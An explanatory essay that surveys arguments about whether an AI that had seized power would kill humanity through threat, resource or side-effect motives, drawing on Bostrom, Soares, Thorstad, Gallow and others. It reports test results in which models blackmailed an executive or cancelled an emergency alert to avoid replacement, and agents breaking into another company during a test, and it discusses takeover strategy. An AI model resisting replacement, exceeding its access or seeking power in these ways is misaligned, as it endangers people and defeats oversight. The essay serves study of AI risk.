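# Why an AI that had taken power might kill humanity without hating it

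## How an AI could kill people without hating them

Some AI safety researchers argue that an AI that took control of the world could kill most or all of humanity without hating anyone. It might kill people because they could interfere with its plans, because it had a use for the matter in their bodies or the land they live on, or because its industry made the planet uninhabitable. Other researchers accept that an AI might take control but doubt that these deaths would follow, mainly because leaving humanity alone would require very little sacrifice from so powerful a system. This debate concerns what happens during or after a successful takeover. A large separate literature covers how likely a takeover is and how one could happen.

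According to Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, what an AI system does depends on the objective it pursues, the actions open to it and the chances people have to intervene. They think that asking whether AI will hate humanity is the wrong question, because it makes the danger seem to depend on a machine developing human-like hostility. Newcomers tend to expect such hostility, since robots in films usually resent their makers.

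### Goals, and the means to them

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) defines an AI as aligned, to a first approximation, if it tries to do what its designers or users want. A misaligned AI has goals that differ from those its developers intended, in ways that matter for how it acts. An AI takeover happens when misaligned AIs gain effectively all power over the world, against human wishes. These definitions don't require an AI to have feelings. A system has a goal here if it picks the actions most likely to bring about a certain result.

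A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental motive is a reason to do something because it helps with a final goal. *The Superintelligent Will*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), gives the example of filing a tax return. Hardly anyone wants to file one for its own sake, but people with very little else in common do it because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of most of the things they want.

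Instrumental convergence is the same idea applied to agents in general. Agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, such as resources and survival. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2008) argued, for example, that unless its designers take special care, a chess-playing robot will resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and gather resources "without regard for anyone else's safety". The robot can't play chess when it is switched off, so staying on serves its goal, and so does having more resources. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture on the same paper, Omohundro (2009) says that more space, time, free energy and matter would help with almost any goal.

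Bostrom turned this into a general thesis, known as instrumental convergence. He wrote that certain instrumental values would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He paired it with his orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit on what its final goal could be, so even a brilliant one might want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay. If he is right, great intelligence would not by itself make an AI kind. Philosophers, including Gallow in *Instrumental Convergence?*, dispute how much instrumental convergence establishes.

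### The builder and the anthill

A hostile AI would want people dead and would give something up to make that happen. An indifferent AI would give human survival no weight, for or against. An AI that cared slightly would give it a very small positive weight. People are truly indifferent less often than they say they are. Someone who claims not to care about ants, but lengthens their stride to avoid stepping on one, cares about ants slightly.

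Nate Soares is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that has long warned of extinction from AI. His argument in *But why would the AI kill us?* covers only an AI that is "truly indifferent" to humanity. When commenters pressed him, he acknowledged that this argument alone does not show that we will probably all die. That conclusion also requires an argument that an AI would not care about people at all.

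An AI that does not hate people could still kill them in several ways. Under the threat motive, it kills people because they could resist it, shut it down or build a rival. Under the resource motive, it kills or displaces them to use their bodies, their land or their surroundings. In side-effect killing, people die from something the AI does for another reason, and their deaths do not help it achieve its aim. Killing under the threat motive is deliberate but does not require hatred, just as a farmer who culls a herd to stop an infection may be fond of the cows.

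A builder can kill the ants on a building site without hating them. If the ants are getting into the wiring, the builder poisons them as an obstacle. If the builder shovels them up to feed chickens, they die as material. If water running off the site drowns a nest at the edge of the plot, those ants die as a side effect, and the builder may never learn they were there.

The cases differ in how the builder would be affected if the ants had all left the night before. The builder with the damaged wiring would be relieved, the builder with the chickens would have lost something, and the builder whose run-off would have drowned the nest would notice no difference.

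Deaths caused by taking land are hard to classify. A builder who wants the ground under an anthill does not need the ants to die and would be just as happy if they moved, but the plot cannot hold both the house and the nest. This fits best under the resource motive, because clearing the occupants is part of getting the land. Writers who use the analogy rarely make such a fine distinction. Soares, interviewed in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), said that humanity would die "as a side effect", like ants under skyscrapers, though strictly read, his example is a case of taking land.

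The physicist Stephen Hawking had used a similar example when answering questions from the public in the Future of Life Institute's *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. He described a hydroelectric project that would flood an anthill, to show that the real risk from AI is competence rather than malice. The writer Sam Harris also used ants as an example, in a talk that Davey (2016) reported. Harris said that people do not hate ants but "annihilate them without a qualm" when their presence seriously conflicts with a human goal.

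The analogy of a builder who destroys an anthill shows that a lack of hatred wouldn't protect people. It is a poor guide to whether an AI would kill people because they could threaten it, since ants, unlike people, can't build a rival to the thing that endangers them. It also doesn't show whether an AI would care as little about people as people do about ants, because an AI, unlike the builder, would have been made by those it endangers and would have learned to think by reading what they wrote.

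### The line about atoms

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote the best-known statement of the view: "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", but people are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". The sentence comes from his essay *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, which he had drafted by August 2006 (Yudkowsky 2006) and which Oxford University Press published in the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* in 2008.

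The sentence combines indifference with the narrowest form of the resource motive, the use of human bodies. It leaves out the threat motive and side-effect killing, and doesn't allow for an AI that cares slightly. The surrounding passage is broader. Yudkowsky imagines an AI able to rearrange matter throughout the solar system, and says this would be fatal unless the AI considered what happened to living things when choosing its arrangement. People who read the sentence on its own often reply that an AI could more easily find everything in a human body elsewhere. Even if that is correct, an AI might still kill people to stop them resisting, or as a side effect of doing something else.

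Bostrom wrote in a footnote that human beings "might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources". Soares quotes the line about atoms and adds two other reasons people might die. Humanity, having built one superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person, could build another, which gives the existing one a reason to act first. An AI could also kill people without touching them if it took the Sun's energy for itself and left the Earth to freeze.

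### When an AI would let people die

Yudkowsky later put the point in economic terms, in a list of claims to which the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) published replies. Leaving a person alive, Yudkowsky argued, has an opportunity cost: the AI forgoes whatever else it could have done with the same atoms. The thought extends easily to the other motives, and gives a general rule. An AI lets humans die when the gain from not sparing them exceeds the weight it puts on their survival plus any use it has for them. In symbols, people die if

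G > W + U

with all three quantities in whatever unit the AI's final goal supplies. For an AI whose goal is to make paperclips, the unit is paperclips.

G is what the AI gains by not sparing people, or equivalently, what it gives up by keeping them alive. It includes safety from resistance, the matter and land that people occupy, and the time saved by not building around them. Any effort that killing them would take is subtracted from these gains.

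W is the weight the AI gives to human survival for its own sake. It is zero for an indifferent AI, slightly above zero for one that cares a little, and negative for a hostile one. U is how useful living people are to the AI as workers, trading partners or sources of information, counting only what it could not get as easily without them.

Suppose a paperclip-making AI expects to end up with 1,000,000 paperclips if it spares humanity and 1,000,001 if it kills everyone, so G is one paperclip. If the AI is indifferent to people and has no use for them, it will kill everyone to gain that one paperclip. If it values human survival at two paperclips, it will spare them. A hostile AI that considered human survival as bad as losing five paperclips would kill people even if doing so left it with four fewer paperclips.

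So a small G does not protect people from an indifferent AI. Soares makes this point about energy. An indifferent AI would have a reason to harvest living things if they yielded more energy than it took to collect, even though they hold very little compared with the Sun, because it could use both sources. If the AI cares slightly about people, the outcome depends on whether it cares more about them than about the little it would lose by sparing them. This is why critics who think that loss would be tiny stress its size.

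W also has to be the weight the AI places on the survival of actual people. In the Clearer Thinking interview, Soares said that humans cared somewhat about wolves, cared more about something that was not quite a wolf, and ended up breeding dogs. An AI with a faint interest in human-like things might treat people the same way. If it could satisfy that interest better with a replacement for humanity, the interest would not add to W.

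The rule can also give a different result while the AI's goals stay the same. Bostrom describes an AI that wants only to calculate the digits of pi. It helps humans as long as that is the best way to get more digits calculated. If circumstances change and it expects more digits from destroying humanity than from cooperating, it starts destroying them at once. Years of good behaviour would show that W + U had so far been larger than G, but not how much W had contributed.

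All of this assumes that the AI chooses actions by comparing their outcomes. An AI that instead followed fixed prohibitions or habits learned in training would need a different analysis.

### What happened to the horses

Horses are a good test of U. Before cars, people fed horses because they pulled things. Cars then did the same work better, so U collapsed and the horse population fell dramatically, although nobody had come to hate horses. Soares acknowledges that there are still plenty of horses around, and attributes this to W, since some people like having them.

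*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* argues that being able to trade with an AI would not guarantee humanity's survival. Under the principle of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, because each can specialise in what it gives up least to make. This suggests that humans would always have something to offer an AI, but the essay points out that the principle assumes the weaker party continues to exist. A horse's labour may have some value and still be worth less than the hay it eats, in which case its owner can send it to the glue factory. The argument is sound, but it cannot show that an AI would be unwilling to support humans whose work was worth less than the resources they needed.

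The comparison with horses fits sudden killing less well. Owners who had no work for horses could breed fewer of them, so the population could shrink without any slaughter. The horses that remain are often well looked after, and their owners decide where and how they live.

### Extinction, mass death and disempowerment

People in the position of those horses would be disempowered, meaning that they would survive without control over their future. Sienicki and Sienicki note that disempowerment could be permanent and still leave people materially prosperous. Extinction means that no member of *Homo sapiens* is left. Mass death, which lies between the two, means that a large share of humanity dies and some people survive.

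Public discussion groups these outcomes together. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, from September 2026, some people use "doom" for literal extinction, while others also use it for the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. Philosophers group them too. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung use "AGI takeover catastrophe" for any of three outcomes: humanity losing control of its future, the disenfranchisement of all humans, or extinction. This is reasonable if the aim is to show that a takeover would be terrible, but it doesn't help in working out whether anyone would survive one.

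Disempowerment, mass death and extinction each need a separate argument. A takeover disempowers people by definition, at least while it lasts, but it does not by definition kill anyone. Sienicki and Sienicki explain that mass death need not mean extinction, because people live scattered across the planet in very different circumstances, and some could adapt to conditions that killed most of the others. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why efforts to intervene, survive and adapt would all fail.

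The decision rule supports the same conclusion, because an AI could apply it to some people and not to others. The AI might gain considerably from killing several billion people who run armies, power stations and data centres, but almost nothing from hunting down the last ten thousand on remote islands. An AI that cared slightly about the human species, rather than each person in it, might be content to let those ten thousand live.

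In a comment under Soares's post, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt distinguished such cases by giving separate estimates for an AI killing more than half of all people, more than 99% of them, and everyone. He did not count it as killing if an AI let everyone live out a normal lifespan but did not allow human civilization to continue afterwards, even though humanity could then go extinct.

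Another commenter there argued that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who ends up controlling the distant universe. The commenter concluded that it would mislead people to tell them they will almost certainly die if the speaker expects only that humanity will lose the universe. Soares agreed that nobody should say humanity will die when they mean that it will be confined to the solar system with primitive technology, but he thought this milder outcome unlikely.

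## Whether an AI would pursue useful means at any human cost

The rule G > W + U describes an AI that acts on every advantage, however small, unless it cares enough about the people in the way. People are rarely so single-minded. Most would find a neighbour's savings useful, but few try to steal them. Every account of an AI killing without hatred must therefore assume that the AI would do what helps it even if people died, not just that doing so would help. This applies even to killing as a side effect, because an AI that noticed its factories were killing people could run them more slowly.

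### An AI indifferent to one region

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), which MIRI announced in *New paper* (2015), attempts to put this step on a mathematical footing. In its model, the universe is divided into regions, and at each step the AI chooses an action in every region. Some actions use up resources such as energy or machinery, some produce them, and the AI can use what it gains in one region in any other. The AI scores the final state of each region and follows the plan that gives the highest total.

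The AI is indifferent to a region if it gives that region the same score whatever happens there, but it may still gain by taking resources out to use elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the term "cheap lunch" for a plan that recovers all the resources it uses and produces something extra. Their example is building solar panels, which take energy to build but later produce more.

Suppose an AI is indifferent to the region where people live, and the region offers a cheap lunch that the AI can start with resources it doesn't need elsewhere. Then at least one of the AI's best plans takes something from that region. This is a weak result, because another plan that leaves the region alone might be just as good. The stronger theorem adds a condition. Let u be the best score the AI can reach in the rest of the universe without the region's resources, and v a score it can reach with them. If

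v > u

then every one of the AI's best plans takes something from the region where people live.

Another theorem covers an AI that cares slightly about the state of the human region. Let d be the largest difference that state could make to the AI's score. The AI still takes resources from the region if v > u + d. In the decision rule, v − u is G, the gain from not sparing the region, and d is the largest possible value of W.

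Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that the proofs are not difficult, and that anyone who already finds the conclusion obvious will find the theorems trivial. The theorems also don't establish how much the AI would take or whether anyone would survive. They count an action as taking resources if it yields anything new at all, so an AI that collected sand from an empty desert would satisfy them. An AI that bought its sand would too, since the AI in the model can trade with people for as long as trade yields more than force.

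### A worked example with two regions

An example adapted from the paper shows when an AI would take everything. There are two regions, each with a row of ten switches that can be on, off or burnt out. The AI starts with no energy. It can burn out any working switch to gain one unit of energy, and can spend one unit to turn another switch on. In its own region all ten switches are off, and it scores one point for each one it turns on. In the human region all ten are on, but they don't count towards its score.

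If the AI leaves the human region alone, it has to burn five of its own switches to turn on the other five, so u is 5. It can turn on all ten of its own switches only by burning all ten in the human region, so v is 10.

Now suppose the AI cares slightly, and scores a tenth of a point for each human switch that stays on. Sparing the region is worth 5 + 1 = 6, which is still less than 10, so it burns them all. If it scored half a point for each switch, the two plans would tie at 10. Above half a point, it would spare the human region.

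Even with a million switches in its own region, the AI would gain half a point for each human switch it burnt. Soares makes the same point about harvesting energy from living things, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares use it against the physicist Frank Tipler, who argued that resources are too abundant for a powerful AI to bother with humanity's share.

The example comes out differently if the AI has a goal that it can complete. An AI that started with ten units of energy could turn on all its own switches at once. Burning the human region would add nothing, so u and v would both be 10 and the AI would have no reason to prefer either plan. The stronger theorem therefore applies only while more resources would still get the AI more of what it wants. Many goals meet this condition, such as making as many paperclips as possible, but fetching a cup of coffee may not.

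If the AI cares about the human region, that may not protect the region either. Suppose people want their switches to alternate between on and off, while the AI likes switches to be on. In the paper's version of this case, the AI burns or turns on essentially every switch in the human region, because it cares about the region's state but wants a different one than the inhabitants do.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model unrealistically treats regions as independent, places the AI outside the world it acts on, and lets it find the best plan however long the search would take. They argue that a powerful system that only approximated this ideal would still strip a region of its resources if it could work out how. Like the decision rule, the model scores only outcomes, so it cannot represent an AI that objects to killing as an act.

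### What "most" goals would favour

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues asked what AIs with many different goals would have in common, without assuming that an AI was indifferent to anything in particular. They worked with reinforcement learning, in which an AI receives a numerical reward for each state it reaches. A reward function lists those rewards, and an optimal policy is a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible over time.

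Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains their result in detail. Suppose one choice leaves the AI with a copy of every option that another choice would leave it, perhaps under different labels, plus others. The choice with more options is then optimal for "most" reward functions. "Most" here means that if we shuffle any reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way, the choice with more options is optimal for at least as many of the shuffled versions as the other choice is.

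For example, a patient robot can either shut down permanently or enter a room with three spots and remain at whichever has the highest reward. The four possible end states have rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0, in some order. Of the 24 ways to assign these rewards, the robot prefers to shut down only in the 6 where shutdown gets the 3, and it stays on in the other 18.

Turner and colleagues inferred that optimal AIs would tend to avoid being switched off. They also conjectured, but did not prove, that such AIs would accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. An argument that AIs would kill people for resources needs this conjecture, because the theorem alone does not establish that AIs would harm others in this way.

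### Useful, pursued, and pursued to catastrophe

David Thorstad, a philosopher who has criticised many arguments about extinction risk, thinks that discussions of instrumental convergence conflate claims of very different strength. Bostrom's thesis combines two of them, which Thorstad calls Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would help with a wide range of goals, and Goal Pursuit is the claim that many intelligent agents would probably pursue those things. A third claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that they would pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

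Thorstad uses himself as an example. Money would help with many of his goals, and he hopes to be paid every month. But he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. So Goal Realization is true of him and money, as is a modest form of Goal Pursuit, but he would not do just anything to get it. Even Goal Realization may have a problem. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin points out that Bostrom's argument requires an account of what it is to "promote" a goal.

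Thorstad argues that the theorem about shuffled rewards does not establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. The theorem concerns whether an AI would resist being switched off, which matters most if the AI already has plans that people would want to stop. It does not show that the AI has such plans, since an AI that wanted to save the whales would also prefer to stay on.

He also shows that this counting method can easily give the opposite result. The robot's designers could replace the single shutdown state with what he calls Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the robot counts sheep and from which it can never return. With ten such states, the highest reward would fall in Dreamland in 10 of every 13 shuffles, so by the same reasoning most robots would choose to go there. If that prediction is sound, designers have an easy way to make AIs safe. But a clever AI might see Dreamland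 as much the same as being switched off, in which case counting states is a poor way to predict what an AI will do.

A defender could reply that staying on really makes more things possible, whereas counting sheep in ten slightly different ways does not. This is plausible, but it requires some idea of which differences an AI would care about, and the theorem was meant to work without one.

Thorstad's last objection is that AIs don't get their goals by shuffling the values placed on outcomes. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it does not follow that he could easily have become one. Listing more possible crimes would increase the number of criminal shuffles without making him any more likely to commit them. This objection seems right about the theorem, which does not cover how training shapes an AI's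 goals, but it does not show that training will work.

Some defenders argue that developers will deploy misaligned AIs and that misaligned AIs will seek power. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. A catastrophe requires an AI that gives far too little weight to human disempowerment, or one that values something else so highly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh that disempowerment.

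He accepts that training sometimes goes wrong. For example, a system rewarded for reducing the number of visibly dry tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head. He thinks such failures tell us little about more capable AIs, because many of them involve very simple systems, while language models understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he calls far from the best, whether it would give every living human a tumour to speed up its search for a cure for cancer. It refused and gave moral reasons.

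That exchange is weak evidence, since a model can give the right answer to a question about murder and act differently when it has a task to finish. The larger point about degrees of misalignment is harder to dismiss, because defenders have consistently offered good reasons to expect some misalignment but much weaker reasons to expect the extreme kind.

Thorstad, however, is writing about whether an AI would disempower humanity, and the debate about killing starts after that has happened. An AI that has taken over against human wishes has already pursued power to the point of catastrophe in his sense. It is not typical of all possible AIs, because those with strong scruples about people would mostly not have tried to take over. This favours the defenders. But his distinction applies again to killing, since a burglar willing to break into a house may still be unwilling to murder its owner.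 An argument that the AI would kill has to show that it gives human lives almost no weight. Seizing power is not enough to establish this, because it shows only that any weight the AI gave to human wishes was too small to stop it.

### Goals chosen at random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests instrumental convergence in another way. He imagines a perfectly rational superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are a random sample from all possible desires. There is no reason to expect her to want one outcome more than another, and knowing how much she wants one outcome doesn't help predict how much she wants any other. He then works out what she would be likely to do.

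In a single choice between two acts, such as continuing to calculate pi or stopping and reusing humanity's atoms, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more acts, or a series of choices, some biases appear. Sia is more likely to choose acts with predictable results, because an unpredictable act averages over many outcomes, some she likes and some she doesn't, and so is less likely to be the best option.

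Sia is also more likely to keep her options open. Suppose someone offers her a different prize each day for five days, and the game ends when she takes one. The first prize has only a one in five chance of being the one she wants most, so she will probably wait. Finally, she tends to keep her present desires, because with different desires she might make choices that she would not like now. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute even this last tendency, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, an AI would have less reason to fear people who wanted to change it.

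Gallow finds no general bias towards gathering resources or staying alive. A bias towards keeping options open can even work against survival. If Sia can either stop safely now or play a round of Russian roulette that gives her further choices if she lives, the bias favours playing. He adds that one outcome can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anyone will pick either.

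Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the defenders. He measures power by the range of results an agent could bring about or make more or less likely. An agent with random goals is more likely than not to take a choice that leaves it able to do everything the alternative would allow, and more. If the choice extends the agent's abilities in every direction, the agent is almost certain to take it.

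Gallow and Tarsney disagree less than they seem to. Both find that an agent with random goals tends to keep its options open. Gallow allows Sia to care about how she reaches an outcome, so a paperclip made peacefully and one made after a massacre count as different outcomes. Tarsney's comparison works best when the same outcome is available by either route. If an AI cares about the route, taking power rules out some outcomes it might want, such as getting its paperclips without having taken power.

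Tarsney also proves that nobody can rank every pair of choices by power without knowing something about the agent's goals. A version of his example has four possible outcomes. One choice lets an AI rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. A second choice lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An AI that wants only to avoid one outcome scores that outcome at 0 and the others at 1. Its expected score is 1 if it rules that outcome out, and 5/6 under the second choice. An AI that wants only one outcome scores it at 1 and the others at 0. Its expected score is 1/3 under the first choice, and 1/2 if it raises the probability of the outcome it wants. So neither choice offers more power to both AIs.

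This problem shrinks when an AI has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty. Tarsney shows that such power would attract almost any agent that maximises expected utility, which is the value of each outcome weighted by its probability. The exceptions are agents that already expect to do very well without it, or that would have to sacrifice a great deal to get it. This is probably the best reply to the sceptics, since an AI in the middle of a takeover has that chance.

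The reply is a better argument that an AI would take power than that it would kill people. An AI with near-absolute power would gain little more by killing everyone, unless people could some day take the power back. Tarsney leaves open when gaining power means taking it from others. He describes friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that each would accept any topping another suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. He thinks power becomes at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't give way, as would probably be the case with people and a misaligned AI.

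Another reply is that random goals are the wrong test. *Instrumental convergence*, an entry on the website GreaterWrong, defines a convergent strategy as one that works best for "most compactly describable goals". Nobody could briefly describe a goal that assigns a random value to every possible history of the world, whereas "make as many paperclips as possible" takes six words. Short goals tend to be open-ended, and the region model gives its strongest results for open-ended goals. But it is not clear that training gives an AI goals like these. A system that learned from billions of pages of human writing might want things that are neither random nor simple.

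### An AI with many values

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, objects to the idea that an intelligent agent has one goal that governs everything it does. Evolution gave animals many separate mechanisms for choosing between actions, which he calls vicarious selectors because they stand in for natural selection. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry before the berry harms it. These mechanisms often conflict. A hungry person eats without restraint, then remembers wanting to lose weight once the hunger fades. Heylighen thinks the conflicts are useful because when one mechanism favors an extreme choice, another usually restrains it.

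He argues that language models absorb a similar mixture of values from human writing. A model asked to design a paperclip factory would not suggest human flesh as a raw material, because nothing it learned would make that a plausible next step. He puts the probability at zero, unless the model has read about Bostrom's thought experiment.

Heylighen also doubts that an AI with one overriding goal could work. To remove every obstacle to making paperclips, it would have to consider hurricanes, termites, software bugs and every living person, every way of dealing with each, and all the ways those measures might interfere with one another. No computer could search through so many possibilities. This is a version of the frame problem, the old difficulty of getting a reasoning system to ignore what is irrelevant.

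The argument about computing power proves too little, because an AI could notice that people were an obstacle without finding every other obstacle. Humans have driven many species to extinction without having a single utility function or identifying everything in their way. The argument about mixed values is better. If an AI's values resembled a human mixture, they would probably include concern for people, and W would be above zero. But that concern might not survive in an AI that had overridden human wishes to take control, and human beings with ordinary values have done terrible things to people who were in their way.

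### What AI models have done in tests

Experiments on existing models offer another kind of evidence. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested 16 models from several developers in fictional workplaces. In one scenario, a model working as a company's email agent learned that an executive planned to replace it and could blackmail him over an affair. When the company's plans also conflicted with the model's assigned goal, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

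Anthropic then built a more extreme scenario, in which the executive was trapped and would die without help, and the model could cancel the emergency alert. Most of the models were willing to cancel it. This is evidence against the claim that a model trained on human writing would never choose such an action. It also shows that GPT-4o's answer about tumours is weak evidence of what a model would do.

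Anthropic stressed that the tests were artificial. The researchers had deliberately left the models few options besides failing at their goal or doing harm, and had placed the important facts so close together that this might have prompted a model to use them. Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in real use. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail 55% of the time when it stated that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% when it stated that it was in a test. Telling models not to endanger people made blackmail less common but did not end it.

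These results don't show whether the models were protecting themselves as a means to their goals or continuing a story whose ending seemed obvious. The difference would not have mattered for the executive, but it matters a great deal for predicting what an AI would do after a takeover. A system that harms people when a story seems to call for it might behave quite differently once it is in charge and has no story to continue. The tests also set one person's life against the model's replacement, so they don't show how the same model would weigh billions of lives against a small gain in resources.

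There is also evidence from outside invented workplaces. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored. If METR is right, the agents harmed an outside company while pursuing a narrow goal, with no sign of malice towards it, as instrumental convergence would predict. But no lives were at stake, so the break-in does not show how much harm to people those agents would have accepted.

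## Killing people to remove resistance or prevent a rival AI

While an AI is taking control, people can fight it or switch it off. After it has won, they can do little to it themselves, but they might build a rival AI that could threaten it. Either danger would give the AI a reason to kill people, even if it bore them no ill will and had no use for anything they owned. The strength of that reason depends mostly on how much more powerful than people the AI has become.

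### While people can still fight back

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that a large population of AIs working together could defeat humanity, meaning that people "could all be killed, enslaved or forcibly contained". Enslaving or containing people would leave them alive, so an AI might not need to kill anyone to defeat humanity. Karnofsky accepts that people could make a takeover harder by trying to switch off the AIs' servers, but this does little to reassure him. As long as people could try this, an AI would be somewhat safer from shutdown with each person who lost the ability to do so.

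Greenblatt writes in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that killing large numbers of people might make a takeover more likely to succeed, or help an AI keep power it had only partly secured. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, had earlier written in reply to *But why would the AI kill us?* that killing most humans might be the easiest way to win a conflict.

Both think this applies above all to weaker AIs. An AI with only a narrow advantage may be unable to make sure people are harmless without killing them. It may also need to threaten people to make them back down, and then carry out some of the threats. An AI with an overwhelming advantage could be just as secure without killing or threatening anyone.

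The decision rule shows why strength matters so much. Let q be the AI's chance of success if it spares people, k its chance if it kills them, and V the value it places on success. Then the gain from killing is

G = (k − q) × V

Since k can't be more than 1, G can't be more than (1 − q) × V. An AI that is nearly certain to win anyway therefore has almost nothing to gain from killing people.

With purely illustrative numbers, a weak AI might have an 80% chance of success if it spares people and a 90% chance if it kills on a large scale, so killing is worth a tenth of everything it hopes to achieve. If it cares about people only slightly, valuing their survival at a thousandth of what it hopes to achieve, it will still kill them. A much stronger AI with the same values might run only a one-in-a-billion risk of failure by sparing people. Killing them would gain it at most a billionth of what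 it hopes to achieve, and it values their survival at least a million times more than that, so it would spare them.

The one-in-a-billion figure is close to Christiano's own guess. He wrote that even a moderately advanced civilization could use much less than a trillionth of its resources and face much less than a one in a billion chance that humanity would seriously inconvenience it. Greenblatt thinks that if the weaker AI cared very slightly about people, that could be enough to save them from the side effects of its industry, which would take few resources to avoid, but probably wouldn't save many from the takeover itself. Preventing those deaths might require keeping people alive to be one of the AI's main aims.

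A truly indifferent AI with no use for people would still kill them for such a small gain. The difference between weak and strong AIs therefore matters only if there is at least a slight reason to keep people alive.

A weak AI is also less able to kill. One commenter under Soares's post thought the first AI to try to wipe out humanity might well lack the power to do it. Greenblatt adds that failed attempts could still kill many people, and that the more rogue AIs there are, the more likely one of them would benefit from killing on a huge scale. The most dangerous AI would then be one that could kill most people but wasn't powerful enough to ignore them.

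How long an AI would stay in that range is uncertain. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, and he suspects that he and Christiano disagree about how hard it would be for a single AI to gain a decisive advantage. If gaining one is easy, an AI might quickly go from being too weak to attack to being so strong that it doesn't need to.

### How killing could backfire

Killing can also make a takeover less likely to succeed. In that case k is smaller than q, and G is negative even without counting how the AI feels about humanity. A government that might have surrendered, or stayed out of the conflict, has a strong reason to fight once it learns that surrender will not save its people. Greenblatt notes that an AI might keep human allies through a transitional period by killing fewer people. It would probably also depend on human labour during that period.

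Threats have a similar limit. People give in to a threat only if they expect that to make them safer. An AI that relied on threats would therefore have a reason to spare those who complied, at least while it needed others to believe that complying would keep them safe. It could still kill a great many people, because some would refuse and others would never be sure what it wanted from them.

Even the winner of a war loses resources. The law professor Peter Salib, interviewed in AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), points out that war uses up resources on weapons and destroys much of what the two sides were fighting over. He imagines people letting misaligned AIs go off and collect their own resources, even all of Jupiter. Dividing resources this way would be better than each side trying to destroy the other.

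Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that the two sides might fight anyway, because people and misaligned AIs would by default be in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither attacked. Suppose peace is worth 3 points to each side and war is worth 1, while a side that attacks when the other holds back gets 4 and its victim gets 0. By attacking, the AI gets 4 points instead of 3 if people hold back, and 1 instead of 0 if they attack, so it attacks in either case. People face the same choice, so both sides attack and get 1 point each when they could have had 3.

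Their remedy is to give AIs certain legal rights, including the right to sue for harm done to them, so that people and AIs could make many small trades that benefit both. A side that attacked would lose all its future trades. If those trades add 2 points to the value of peace in the example, peace is worth 5 and a surprise attack is still worth 4, so an AI that expects people to hold back will hold back too. It will still attack if it expects them to attack, so peace also depends on each side trusting the other to hold back.

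That trust is hard to build when one side keeps getting stronger. People who made an agreement with an AI today couldn't be sure it would keep it once it no longer feared them. They would have a reason to act while they still could, and the AI, knowing this, would have a reason to act first. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. It might lead an AI to kill people it would otherwise have been content to live beside, because neither side could make a believable promise. An AI with effectively all power could break a contract with very little to fear, so the legal remedy is much more useful before a takeover than after one.

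### Building another superintelligence

Soares's argument about what comes after a takeover is short, and it can be set out in three premises:

1. People who have built one superintelligence could build another if left unchecked.
2. The new superintelligence could threaten the first AI's hold on the world, even if people alone could not.
3. Killing everyone would be easier than protecting the first AI against whatever people built next, and easier than watching them closely enough to stop them.

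An AI that gave human survival no weight would therefore kill everyone. Soares gives the risk of people creating rival AIs as a further reason to kill them, besides the energy an AI could get from living things, and he thinks it would apply early. In a footnote about trade, he first suggests that an AI would take people apart once it could make something more useful out of them, then corrects himself and says it would do so sooner, to stop them from creating other AIs.

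People would still know how to build AI after a takeover, but they would also need the equipment. The most capable AIs today need advanced chips, very specialised factories to make them, and data centres that use as much electricity as a city. An AI with effectively all power over the world would already control these. People could build a second superintelligence only if the AI let them keep the equipment or rebuild it, and rebuilding it would probably take many years.

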